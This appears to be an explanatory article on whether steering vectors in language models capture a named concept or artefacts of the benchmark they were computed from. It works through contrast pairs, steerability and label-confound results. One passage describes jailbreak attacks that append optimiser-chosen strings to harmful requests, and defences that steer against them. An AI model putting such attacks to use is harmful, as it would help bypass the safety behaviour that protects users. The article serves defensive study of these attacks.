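# Do steering vectors identify a concept or an artefact of the benchmark they were computed from?

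## How a steering vector is computed from a benchmark, and three things it may contain

A steering vector is a direction in a language model's internal activations, the lists of numbers it computes while turning input text into output text. Adding the vector to those activations while the model generates an answer changes the model's behaviour, for example by making it refuse more requests or agree with the user more often. Researchers usually compute the vector from a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with labelled answers, and name it after the concept the benchmark targets, such as honesty, refusal or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

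A steering vector computed from a sycophancy benchmark reflects whatever distinguishes the sycophantic answers from the others. Sycophancy is presumably part of this, but the two groups of answers may also differ in length, wording, format or language. Whether it is accurate to call this a sycophancy vector depends on how much of it comes from sycophancy and how much from these other differences.

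### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector that passes through a stack of layers. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, describes the two parts of a layer: attention, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron, which processes each position on its own. Each part adds its output to the vector that it receives. If h is the vector at one position as it enters a layer, then, leaving aside a normalisation step:

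h′ = h + attention(h and the vectors at earlier positions)

h″ = h′ + perceptron(h′)

Each layer adds to a running sum called the residual stream, and the value of that sum at a given layer and position is the activation there. Steering depends on this additive form because anything added to the sum at one layer carries forward to all later layers. It also relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the conjecture that models encode concepts as directions in activation space.

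### Contrastive activation addition

Steering vectors are usually computed by contrastive activation addition. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to seven behaviours, using hundreds of pairs of prompts for each, whereas earlier work had subtracted the activations of a single pair.

One of their benchmarks concerns corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction or change. A sample question asks the model whether it consents to a change that would make it use more slang and less formal language, with A for yes and B for no. The researchers make two copies of the question, identical except for the answer letter at the end. The positive copy ends with the corrigible answer, here A, and the negative copy ends with B. The two copies form a contrast pair, which should differ only in the target concept.

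The model then processes both copies, and the researchers record the activation at the answer letter, at one chosen layer. They have a reason to pick that position. Everything before the letter is the same in both copies and favours neither behaviour, whereas after the letter the model typically goes on to justify the option it has been given. So the activation at the letter plausibly contains information about which behaviour is under way. Subtracting the negative activation from the positive one gives a difference for that question, and the steering vector is the average of these differences over all n questions in the sample:

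v = (1/n) × Σ [a(q, y⁺) − a(q, y⁻)]

Here q is a question, y⁺ and y⁻ are its positive and negative answers, and a( ) is the activation at the chosen layer and position. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) notes that for matched pairs this average equals the mean of the positive activations minus the mean of the negative ones. The formula is therefore commonly called difference of means. Panickssery and colleagues computed each vector from between 290 pairs (for corrigibility) and 1,000 pairs (for sycophancy and hallucination).

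To steer, they replace each activation h at the chosen layer with h + λv, where λ is the steering strength. Positive values push towards the behaviour and negative values away from it. They chose the layer by testing all of them for the largest effect, which came at or near layer 13 in the smaller of their two models, the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 Chat. In the 13-billion-parameter version, the average probability of the corrigible answer on 50 held-out questions was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 at a strength of 1 and 0.45 at −1. The sycophancy vector had a much smaller effect in the same test, and a strength of 1 slightly lowered the average probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60. Higher strengths did not solve this problem because they made the generated text worse.

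These held-out questions have the same format as the questions used to compute the vector. We would therefore expect a good score on them whether the vector contained corrigibility or some other feature that goes with the corrigible answers in this benchmark.

Papers that use the same name for the method differ in where they add the vector. Panickssery and colleagues add it at every token position after the user's prompt, while *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) adds it only at the last token, so the two papers' effect sizes are not directly comparable.

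Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, instead take the first principal component of the difference vectors, the single direction along which they vary most. This method works without labels. The component has a length of 1, so a researcher has to find a suitable strength. Tan and colleagues prefer the difference of means partly because its length already suits the model's activations, and they cite earlier work that found the two directions to be very similar. The choice probably matters little for what a vector contains, because a feature that consistently accompanies the concept across pairs can enter either calculation.

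### Probes and steering vectors

A linear probe is a classifier that reads a property from activations without changing them. Given an activation h, it computes a weighted sum w·h + b and classifies the property as present if the result is above zero. Researchers train the weights on labelled examples. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes representation reading, which locates a property in the activations, from representation control, which modifies them.

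One direction can serve both purposes, and some methods combine them. Inference-time intervention, as Akar describes it, uses probes to select the attention heads (the separate units in a layer's attention part) whose activity best distinguishes true answers from false ones. It then shifts the activity of those heads along the difference between their mean activity on true answers and on false ones.

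Probes and steering provide different kinds of evidence. An accurate probe shows that a linear rule can recover the label from the activations, but the model may not use that information to produce its answer. When steering succeeds, we know that adding the vector changes the output, but the change may come from a feature in the vector other than the intended concept. Much of the research on truth and deception tests probes, so its results may not hold for steering vectors with the same name.

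### Concept, benchmark artefact and sampling noise

It helps to write the vector as a sum:

v = concept + benchmark artefact + sampling noise

The concept part is the shift in activations that the concept itself produces. A benchmark artefact is a feature that accompanies the positive examples throughout one benchmark but is not part of the concept. Sampling noise is the part of the vector that would change if the researchers drew different examples from the same benchmark.

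The slang question shows how an artefact could arise, because its corrigible answer is also "yes". If most questions in a benchmark were like this, agreement would accompany corrigibility, and the average difference would contain both. Panickssery and colleagues argue that varying only the answer cancels out confounding variables. Subtraction does cancel anything the two copies share, such as the topic of the question, but averaging preserves any difference between the two answers that recurs in the same direction across pairs.

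The answer letter is the easiest case to deal with. Panickssery and colleagues found that they could always separate activations by letter, whatever the behaviour. They could also separate them by behaviour, but only from about a third of the way through the layers. Tan and colleagues therefore randomise which letter marks the positive answer (and, where it applies, whether "yes" or "no" does), so that the difference between the letters largely averages out.

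Randomising controls for the features an experimenter has thought of. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) lists topic, writing style and length as irrelevant information that a difference of means can encode, and warns that implicit imbalances can remain even in an explicitly balanced dataset. Length could affect the vector even when the paired inputs differ only in their final letter. Both inputs contain both answer options, but the final letter selects one of them. If the corrigible option is usually longer, the activation at that letter may partly encode the choice of the longer option.

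Sampling noise behaves differently, because it shrinks as the sample grows. With independent pairs its typical size falls with the square root of their number, so four times as many pairs halve it. To check whether a sample is large enough, researchers can recompute the vector from samples of different sizes and compare directions by cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products, and dividing by the denominator removes the effect of their lengths. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In a space of thousands of dimensions, two directions picked at random are almost at right angles.

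*DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026) reports such a check for difference-of-means vectors for 28 languages in six models. It compares vectors computed from the first 100, 200 and so on up to 1,000 sentences of FLORES, a collection of translated sentences, with the vector from all 1,000. With 100 sentences, the lowest cosine for any language, averaged over layers, ranged from about 0.96 in the Aya models to about 0.86 in Qwen2.5-7B. These figures are slightly inflated because the smaller samples are subsets of the largest one, but noise still looks like a modest problem here.

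The check cannot detect an artefact, because all the sentences come from FLORES and any peculiarity that affects one language's sentences throughout the collection would be in every version of that language's vector. The same problem affects Panickssery and colleagues' claim that hundreds of diverse pairs reduce noise and so encode the behaviour more precisely. A larger sample does reduce noise, but the vector then converges to the sum of the concept and the artefact, so the larger the artefact, the less precisely the vector encodes the behaviour.

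### A worked example in two coordinates

Suppose that only two coordinates of the activations matter. The first is the concept, say sycophancy, and the second is answer length. Suppose also that the samples are so large that the noise is negligible. Three benchmarks then give three vectors:

- Benchmark A gives (2, 3). Its positive answers are more sycophantic than its negative answers, and also longer.
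- Benchmark B gives (2, −2). Its positive answers are more sycophantic to the same degree, but shorter.
- Benchmark C gives (0, 3). It does not measure sycophancy at all, whatever its name, and its positive answers are merely longer.

The table compares them. The last column assumes a steering strength of 1.

| Vectors | Concept in common? | Cosine similarity | Movement along the second vector's direction after adding the first |
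|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | yes | −0.20 | −0.71 |
| A and C | no | 0.83 | 3.00 |
| B and C | no | −0.71 | −2.00 |

For A and B, the products add up to 2 × 2 + 3 × (−2) = −2, and dividing by the two lengths, √13 and √8, gives a cosine of −0.20. A and B contain the same amount of the concept and C contains none of it, but someone who looked only at the cosines would conclude that A and C stand for the same thing and that A and B are close to unrelated.

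A transfer test, in which researchers compute a vector on one benchmark and try it on another, can mislead in the same way. Assume that the score on each benchmark rises as activations move along that benchmark's own vector. Adding A moves activations backwards along B's direction, so the sycophancy score on B falls, even though A raises the concept coordinate by 2. On C, adding A moves activations by 3.00, exactly as far as C's own vector would, so the test succeeds completely because of answer length alone. If the score on B instead depended only on the concept coordinate, adding A would raise it. The result therefore depends on how the benchmark turns answers into scores, and the vectors do not contain that information.

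Combining benchmarks can help. The average of A and B is (2, 0.5), which has a cosine of 0.97 with the concept axis, against 0.55 for A alone and 0.71 for B alone. The cosine rises because the two length artefacts have opposite signs and nearly cancel. The average of A and C is (1, 3), whose cosine with the concept axis is only 0.32, lower than for A alone. To benefit, a researcher needs benchmarks that share the concept but not the artefact, and must check this by some means other than comparing the vectors.

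Real activations are harder to analyse than this because they have thousands of unlabelled coordinates, and the concept and artefact may not lie at right angles. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) computed vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt, using 36 datasets, and found that they pointed in distinct directions yet steered about equally well. The vectors may share a concept part and differ in their artefacts, or several quite different directions may change the same behaviour.

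### Four views

Researchers have drawn four broad conclusions from results of this kind. Some, including Panickssery and colleagues and Zou and colleagues, hold that a well-constructed vector identifies the model's own direction for the concept. Others hold that the vector largely reflects its benchmark, a view supported by Tan and colleagues' finding that steering often depends on spurious features of the prompt template. A third view is that models encode the concept and the format separately, so what a vector contains depends on which parts of the model it comes from. A fourth is that many different vectors produce the same behaviour, so behavioural tests alone cannot establish which of them, if any, represents the concept.

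## The case that a steering vector identifies a concept

Researchers who regard a sycophancy vector as the model's own direction for sycophancy rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which predates large language models. In 2013 Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues showed that arithmetic on word vectors could reflect meaning. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gave a result close to "queen". Park, Choe and Veitch formalised the hypothesis for modern language models in 2023.

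Zou and colleagues built a research programme on the hypothesis. They called their approach top-down because it starts from a concept rather than from individual neurons. The researcher writes prompts that evoke the concept, finds a direction that corresponds to it, and uses that direction to read or control the model. On this view, a benchmark is only used to locate something the model already has, so different benchmarks for the same concept should locate the same thing.

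### Local and global linearity

Put as a formula, the hypothesis is that each concept C has a vector c such that, for any input x,

a(x with C) − a(x without C) = k(x) c + r(x)

Here a( ) is the activation at a given layer, k(x) is a positive number that may vary with the input, and r(x) is whatever else differs between the two versions. If r(x) has no consistent direction across inputs, it averages out, and a difference of means over any large sample gives a multiple of c.

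A good score on the source benchmark supports much less than this. Let s(h) be the measured behaviour as a function of the activation h. If s is smooth, then for a small steering strength λ

s(h + λv) ≈ s(h) + λ v·∇s(h)

where the gradient ∇s(h) is the direction in which the score rises fastest at h. This approximation holds for every smooth function, however curved. Steering with a small λ therefore works whenever v points broadly the same way as the gradients at the activations that the benchmark produces. Success on 50 held-out questions in one format shows that a single vector suits 50 similar activations, which is local linearity. The hypothesis is a claim of global linearity, since it requires the same c for multiple-choice questions, open conversation and text in Hindi.

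Suppose a model represented sycophancy along (1, 0) when it answered multiple-choice questions and along (0, 1) in conversation. A vector computed from either setting would steer well there and have no effect in the other, even if both datasets were free of artefacts. The first vector would correctly identify sycophancy in multiple-choice questions, but calling it a "sycophancy vector" would wrongly imply that it also worked in conversation. Evidence that steering vectors identify concepts across settings therefore has to cover many concepts, many kinds of text and several languages.

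### One procedure for 512 concepts

In February 2026, Daniel Beaglehole, Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, Enric Boix-Adserà and Mikhail Belkin published in *Science* a study that used a single procedure for steering. The study covered 512 concepts, according to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026). MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* gives examples from each of the five classes of concept: fears (of marriage, insects or buttons), experts (a medievalist), moods (boastful), fondness for a place (Boston) and personas (Ada Lovelace).

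Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, reuse the study's concepts and describe how it extracts a vector. The prompts ask for the model's thoughts on general statements, such as "Truth is objective". Half of them begin with a prefix that evokes the concept, for example an instruction to personify someone who is afraid of marriage, and the other half have no prefix. The researchers then train a predictor f, called a recursive feature machine, to tell from an activation whether the prompt had the prefix. From the predictor they compute the matrix

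M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(hᵢ) ∇f(hᵢ)ᵀ

where ∇f(hᵢ) is the direction in which the prediction changes fastest at the i-th activation. The concept vector is the top eigenvector of M, the single direction that accounts for most of this change. Each layer has its own vector, and the researchers steer by adding the vectors at nearly all layers.

These prompts are not well-matched contrast pairs, because those with a prefix are longer and contain an instruction that the others lack. A vector could therefore include a general feature, such as having been asked to play a part. But a feature common to all the datasets cannot explain why one vector produces a fear of marriage and another a love of Boston. This specificity supports the view that a steering vector identifies a concept, although the prefix's own words could still influence the vector, since "marriage" appears in every positive prompt for that fear.

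The team also steered towards several concepts at once by adding a weighted sum of their vectors, for instance to produce dishonest content in a poetic style. This should work if concepts are directions, because adding two vectors moves the activations along both unless the two are opposed. UC San Diego reports that the method also worked in languages such as Chinese and Hindi, but gives no success rates for them.

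Davarmanesh and colleagues tested the *Science* study's original procedure on all 512 concepts in Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, and it succeeded for 49.3% of them. It worked for 99% of the moods but only about 10% of the fears. The *Science* team found newer and larger models easier to steer, so the success rate may be higher in other models.

### Vectors averaged over stories in five languages

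The *Science* study draws each vector from one style of prompt. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) varied the text instead. They defined 1,036 concepts relevant to AI safety, each with an opposite, such as admitting an error and hiding it. Two language models wrote 1,000 stories for each concept and 1,000 for its opposite, in English, Mandarin, Russian, Spanish and German and in ten genres, including diaries, news and fables. Each story about a concept is paired with one about its opposite that has the same premise and characters, so that only the concept is meant to differ. The stories, about two million in total, cost roughly $500.

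The vector for a concept is the difference of means over all its stories. This average gives little weight to an artefact that occurs in only one language or genre, but full weight to one that accompanies the concept in all of them. The design thus applies the idea of combining sources that share a concept but not their artefacts.

With this much text, sampling noise almost disappears. Vectors from two separate halves of the stories have a median cosine similarity of 0.994 to 0.995, depending on the model. Vectors from only eight stories a side are much less similar, at 0.39 to 0.47, but they still separate the two sides in new stories with a median AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93. (AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) A vector can therefore classify well long before its direction has settled, which is a reason not to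 infer from accurate classification that the direction is right.

The researchers also left out one language at a time, computed the vector from the other four and used it to classify the stories in the missing language. The median AUROC was between 0.997 and 0.999 in the three models tested, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and gemma-2-9b. It was about as high when they left out a genre, or used one writer model's stories to classify the other's. Despite these high scores, the vectors differed in direction. A vector computed without a given language had a median cosine of about 0.95 with that language's own vector, but the median cosine between the two writer models' vectors was only about 0.87. The writer model's style may affect a vector more than the language does.

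Vocabulary is a possible artefact. The word "sorry" appears in 39 of the 200 English stories about admitting an error and in none of those about hiding one. A classifier that saw only words and two-word phrases separated the English stories with a median AUROC of 0.986, so word choice alone is enough for near-perfect scores on new stories. To test whether the vectors depend on distinctive words, Scherbakov and colleagues replaced the 30 most distinctive words on each side with neutral nouns for ten concepts and recomputed the vectors. Eight of the ten kept a cosine of 0.94 to 0.98 with the original, though one fell to 0.78. Most of these vectors evidently do not depend on a short list of words, but they could still depend on subtler differences in wording.

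To test steering, the researchers used 24 neutral prompts per concept and steered each model towards the concept and towards its opposite. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for expression of the concept, relevance to the prompt and fluency. The harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero, averaged 1.24 for Qwen3-8B, 1.27 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.18 for gemma-2-9b at each model's best setting. These scores are moderate. Under strong steering, with an added vector half as long as a typical activation, 47% of Qwen's answers steered towards the opposite of the concept were highly repetitive.

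Scherbakov and colleagues also tested their vectors, which they had computed from stories, against attacks on language models. Some attacks append a string of apparently meaningless characters to a harmful request, chosen by an optimiser to make the model comply. The researchers found the concept vectors along which such strings moved the activations most, and steered in the opposite direction. The average harmfulness score of Qwen's answers fell from 0.527 to 0.079, compared with 0.377 for random vectors of matched strength. Llama's score fell from 0.340 to 0.201, compared with 0.332 for random vectors. Vectors computed from fiction therefore changed behaviour on a safety benchmark more than random vectors did. However, the experiment used only the vectors most closely aligned with the attacks' effects, so it does not show that all 1,036 would transfer this well.

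The vectors also do not isolate each concept from its neighbours. In Qwen, the vector for warmth versus coldness has a cosine of 0.943 with the vector for empathy versus indifference. The difference between the two vectors is larger than sampling noise can explain, so they are distinct, but adding either would move activations a long way along the other. Human concepts overlap too, and a defender of the view can accept this as long as "the direction for warmth" does not have to mean a direction that affects only warmth.

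### Why a language signature need not stop a vector from working

Scherbakov and colleagues measured the Mandarin offset, which is the concept vector from the Mandarin stories minus the average vector from the other four languages. It was only 9 to 12% as long as the five-language vector, so the concept seems to have nearly the same direction in Mandarin as in the other languages. They could still usually tell from the difference between two matched stories whether the stories were in Mandarin. The median AUROC for this was 0.942 in Qwen and higher in the other two models.

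Since each language supplies a fifth of the stories, the relation between the vectors is simple. Write m for the average of the other four languages and o for the Mandarin offset:

five-language vector = m + o/5

Mandarin vector = m + o = five-language vector + 4o/5

The Mandarin part of the five-language vector is therefore about 2% of its length. The vector from Mandarin alone differs from the average by at most 0.8 × 12%, or just under 10%, so the cosine between the two is above 0.995 whichever way the offset points.

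A classifier can still detect such a small offset, because detection depends on how widely the stories scatter in that direction, not on the concept vector's length. Suppose the concept vector is 100 units long and the offset is 10 units at right angles to it. If story differences have a standard deviation of 4 units along the offset, the Mandarin group lies 2.5 standard deviations from the rest, which gives an AUROC of about 0.96 for normal distributions. But adding the five-language vector still moves a Mandarin activation almost exactly as far along the Mandarin concept direction as it moves activations in other languages along theirs.

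This geometry allows steering to work across languages but doesn't guarantee it, because a model's output could be unusually sensitive to the small component that differs. Scherbakov and colleagues tried steering Qwen in seven languages, including Korean and Arabic, which the stories do not cover, and it mostly failed. On the scale of 0 to 2, expression of the concept averaged 0.24 to 0.30 at the lowest steering strength and no more than 0.10 at higher ones. Steering did about as badly with English, German and Spanish prompts as with the rest, so the language of the prompt is probably not the cause. The steering strength is a more likely cause, because even the lowest setting was at least twice as strong as the strongest in the main experiment. These vectors have therefore been shown to work across languages for reading activations, but not for steering.

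### Predictions, and a reply to failures

If a steering vector identifies a concept, a vector computed from a new, large enough sample should point in the same direction. Vectors computed from two benchmarks for the same concept should share a component, and adding one of them should usually shift behaviour on the other benchmark in the intended direction, even if artefacts weaken the effect. The same should hold for vectors computed in different languages. Consistent with this, *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) found that vectors computed in English steer better than vectors computed in the language of the prompt and answer.

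A failed transfer would not always refute the view, because the concept may have a direction that a badly built dataset missed. Scherbakov and colleagues give the example of a vector for calm computed by comparing calm with the average of many other emotions. Most of those emotions are negative, so the vector largely reflects the general contrast between positive and negative feeling. If it made a model cheerful instead of calm, the comparison would be at fault, and contrasting calm with anxiety might still recover the intended direction.

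Experiments by Davarmanesh and colleagues support a related reply, that the researcher may have looked for the direction in the wrong place. They kept the dataset and the predictor fixed and changed only the token whose activations they used. Using a different token from the end of the prompt raised the success rate for fears from about 10% to about 75%. When they instead chose the token at each layer automatically, based on its attention to the prefix, the rate for all 512 concepts rose from 49.3% to 78.2%. Also changing the training labels and the choice of layers raised it to about 95%. Hundreds of concepts that had seemed impossible to steer in this model therefore had a usable direction.

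The reply about datasets is circular if the only sign of a bad dataset is that its vector failed. Davarmanesh and colleagues avoid this problem with tokens because their rule selects a token without using the steering results. A defender of the global claim would likewise have to set criteria for a good dataset before seeing the steering results, such as balanced lengths, varied formats and a clearly specified opposite. If vectors from several datasets that met those criteria had little sampling noise but still steered only in their own formats, that would be evidence against a single direction for the concept.

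## The case that a steering vector records its benchmark

A difference of means keeps every consistent difference between the positive and negative examples, intended or not. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) gives the example of an "age" direction for an image generator. When the direction is computed from prompts that mostly describe old men, moving along it changes the person's gender as well as their age.

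Unwanted differences are harder to spot in text. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) reports that positive and negative prompts often differ in length, syntax, shared words, answer format and how the task is framed. Those who think a steering vector records its benchmark believe these differences account for much of the vector's effect. They can accept that models have directions for concepts, but they argue that the usual way of computing a vector often fails to isolate those directions.

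### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan and colleagues tested steering in Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat on 40 multiple-choice datasets. Most of the datasets came from Model-Written Evaluations, a collection of questions that a language model wrote. For each dataset, they computed a vector from 40% of the questions and tested it on a separate 50%.

Their measure starts from logits, the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. For each question they take

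m = logit(positive answer) − logit(negative answer)

and measure m at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They then fit a straight line to the results, and its slope is the steerability. If m rises steadily from −1 at the lowest strength to 2 at the highest, steerability is 1. A negative slope means that steering towards the behaviour makes the model less likely to choose it.

Earlier studies had mostly reported averages over a whole test set. Tan and colleagues also calculated a slope for each input, and found some negative slopes in every dataset. In several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the inputs. When a dataset's median steerability was low, the slopes often formed two clusters, sometimes with one below zero. The researchers repeated the search for the best layer on the worst datasets and nearly always found the layer they had already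 used, so a poor choice of layer doesn't explain these results.

Two clusters suggest a hidden variable with two values, and the answer letter is an obvious candidate. The researchers therefore compared questions where A marked the positive answer with questions where B did, and likewise for "Yes" and "No". Average steerability differed greatly between these groups. The vector for one corrigibility dataset worked better when the positive answer was B, while a self-awareness vector worked better when it was A. In most datasets, steering worked better when the positive answer was "Yes" than when it was "No". The letter and the word explained much of the variation in steerability between inputs in some datasets, but left most of it unexplained in others.

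This is surprising because Tan and colleagues had balanced both features before computing the vectors. Some simple algebra shows how a bias could survive. Suppose that each unit of steering raises the positive answer's logit, relative to the negative one, by c because of the behaviour. Suppose that it also raises A's logit relative to B's by b, whatever the two letters stand for. Then

steerability when A is positive = c + b

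steerability when B is positive = c − b

If c is 0.5 and b is 0.8, the two values are 1.3 and −0.3. Half the inputs move the wrong way, even though the average is 0.5.

Balancing keeps the difference between the letters out of the vector, but it does not control how later layers respond to the vector. Those layers are non-linear, and the vector may still push their output towards one letter. Tan and colleagues do not establish that this causes the bias, but they distinguish the bias from a model's ordinary preference for one letter. An ordinary preference adds the same amount to m at every steering strength, so it moves the line up or down without changing its slope. Correcting for that preference therefore cannot remove the bias.

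On a balanced test set, however, b cancels, so the average slope is c. If that average is clearly positive, the vector has some effect on the behaviour that the answer letter can't explain. But c may still include the effect of another feature of the positive answers, such as their length.

A steering vector can also have the opposite of its intended effect on some inputs without any artefact. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that vectors with a positive average effect often had the opposite effect on individual inputs. Steering worked better when the activation differences from individual contrast pairs pointed in similar directions. If a name such as "self-awareness" covers several things that the model represents separately, the average of their directions may work on some inputs and not others. Opposite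 effects are therefore good evidence that a vector does not track one concept across all inputs, but weaker evidence that it tracks an artefact.

Tan and colleagues also found that datasets that were easy to steer in Llama tended to be easy to steer in Qwen, with a rank correlation of 0.77. They conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. The correlation fits the view that vectors record their benchmarks, but it would also appear if different models learned similar concepts and some concepts were easier to steer than others. Davarmanesh and colleagues made hundreds of concepts steerable while keeping the same prompts, which counts against a strong version of the conclusion.

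### When every correct answer has the same label

Answer letters are easy to balance because they have nothing to do with the content of a question. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) studies a task where the label is part of the answer. The model reads two statements and decides whether the second follows from the first ("entailment") or conflicts with it ("contradiction"). The main example is a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which answered "entailment" almost every time. On a test of 16,384 items, it missed all 4,957 contradictions, including simple ones where a person is said to be married to herself.

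The researchers tried to fix this with a steering vector. They took the model's average activation on 100 contradictions it had labelled correctly and subtracted its average on 100 it had labelled wrongly. They hoped the difference would represent sound reasoning about contradictions.

To see what else it contains, let r be whatever sound reasoning adds to the activations, and let C and E be the parts that go with writing "contradiction" and "entailment". Let p be the share of successes in which the model wrote "contradiction", and q the same share among failures. If everything else is equal between the two groups and amounts to x, then

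mean of successes = x + r + pC + (1 − p)E

mean of failures = x + qC + (1 − q)E

v = r + (p − q)(C − E)

Every item is a contradiction and there are only two labels, so the model wrote "contradiction" in all the successes and "entailment" in all the failures. Therefore p = 1, q = 0, and the vector is r + (C − E). It contains the full difference between the labels, however many examples the researchers use. If the model reasons the same way in successes and failures, r is zero and the vector is just C − E.

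This mistake is easy to make. When a model's errors fall mostly in one class, a researcher who wants to correct them will naturally take examples from that class, where success and the label are the same thing. The formula also applies to other two-valued features. For example, if p is the share of successes with a long answer and q is the share of failures with one, p − q determines how much of the length difference enters the vector.

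### The Cross-Rule Transfer test

Yuan and Vlachos tested the repair on the original benchmark by adding the vector at layer 13 of 16, but only for the types of item that involve contradictions. The model labelled all of these items correctly, but a model that wrote "contradiction" every time would have achieved the same score.

Their Cross-Rule Transfer test checks whether the vector improves the model's reasoning or merely favours one label. The researcher finds logical rules that the unsteered model already applies with at least 95% accuracy, adds the vector on every item that uses them, and counts the new errors. Better reasoning should leave these answers correct, but a bias toward one label should make the model give that label where it is wrong.

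Steering reduced the model's accuracy on 500 entailment items from 99.6% to 40.4%. The model labelled 298 of them "contradiction", compared with two before steering. A vector based on the first principal component instead of the difference of means produced a similar fall, to 44.2%. A vector computed from the model's failures on MNLI, a collection of more natural sentences, similarly reduced accuracy to 35.4% on rules the model had mastered.

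Two further experiments support the label explanation. In one, Yuan and Vlachos left the activations unchanged and added a constant to the logit of the target label. On three other reasoning benchmarks, this had exactly the same effect on accuracy as steering, which is less surprising given that they had chosen the constant to match the shift that steering caused. On one of the three, which concerns family relations, accuracy stayed at 50% after steering even though the model switched from answering "entailment" every time to answering "contradiction" every time.

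The other experiment separately steered the model's written reasoning and the label that follows it. Steering only the label token corrected all the contradictions, while steering only the reasoning corrected none. This is the best evidence that r has little effect here, since a vector that improved reasoning should help when it is added during the reasoning.

The figures above are for a steering strength of 1.5. The results for weaker steering are harder to interpret. Yuan and Vlachos write that no strength corrects contradictions without damaging entailments, yet they also report 100% accuracy at strengths of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, on a test where the unsteered model scored 69.6%. That 69.6% is the model's score on the full mix of entailments and contradictions, but an appendix describes the same figures as covering contradictions only. If they do cover the mix, weaker steering corrected the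 contradictions without damaging the entailments.

Even this would not show that the vector contains reasoning. The model might favour "entailment" on every item, but less strongly on contradictions. A small constant push towards "contradiction" would then reverse only the wrong answers. The model would already have had the information it needed, and steering would have corrected its threshold.

It's unclear how far the result generalises, because it comes mainly from a model with one billion parameters. Yuan and Vlachos tested only one other model, Qwen-3.5-9B-Instruct, which got just 45.2% of the entailment items right to begin with, too low for the test to be valid. They also didn't measure the cosine similarity between the vector and the label direction in the model's output weights, so the evidence that the two are aligned is indirect.

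### Does the concept survive in a confounded vector?

A vector can fail the Cross-Rule Transfer test and still contain something useful, because the test shows only which part of the vector dominates the behaviour. If v = r + (C − E) and the label part, C − E, is large, steering will cause false contradictions whatever r is.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* reports an experiment which suggests that a steering vector can still capture its concept when the data are severely confounded. The paper computes two vectors for each of ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, one from each of two datasets of equal size. One dataset had a natural mix of topics, while about 90% of the examples in the other came from a single group of topics. Each vector was the concept's average activation minus the average over all classes, which is closely related to the difference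 of means.

With the skewed data, the vector had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction, so the topic accounted for about 72% of the vector's squared length (0.849²). The steering score, which runs from 0 to 2 and combines expression of the concept with relevance and fluency, fell from 0.565 with balanced data to 0.306. Subtracting the topic component from the skewed vector raised the score to 0.583, slightly above the balanced result, so the rest of the vector evidently still contained the concept.

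Both sides can use this result. It shows that an ordinary imbalance in a dataset can make up most of a vector and nearly halve its effect, but also that the damage is reversible, at least when the researcher knows what the artefact is. Here the researchers had planted the artefact themselves and could compute its direction from topic labels. Nobody has a list of the artefacts to subtract from a published sycophancy vector.

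Balancing the dataset in advance runs into a similar problem. The label disappears from the vector when p = q, and a researcher could arrange this by including both classes among the successes and both among the failures. Yuan and Vlachos suggest this but report no results. Balancing would require entailment items that the model had wrongly labelled "contradiction", and the model made only about 30 errors of any kind on 11,427 entailment items. As a model's errors become more one-sided, the confound gets worse and there are fewer examples to correct it. Balancing is much easier when the researcher writes both answers, as in Panickssery and colleagues' contrast pairs, because it doesn't depend on the model making a particular mistake.

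### A search for knowledge that found the most prominent feature

Researchers who study truthfulness met a related problem before steering vectors became common. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search, a way to train a linear probe for truth without telling it which answers are true. The probe receives two copies of each question, x⁺ with the answer "yes" and x⁻ with the answer "no", and gives each a probability p of being true. Training minimises

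[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second discourages the probe from giving both copies a probability of 0.5. Burns and colleagues argued that few features of a model other than its knowledge would satisfy these conditions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the question can reduce both terms of the probe's loss to zero. Let h be 1 if the question mentions an animal and 0 otherwise, and set p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The first term becomes (h − h)² = 0, and the second is also 0 because either h or 1 − h is zero. The probe gets a perfect score by detecting whether the question mentions an animal. Consistency therefore can't distinguish knowledge from other features,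 although the proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe or that a linear probe could compute h.

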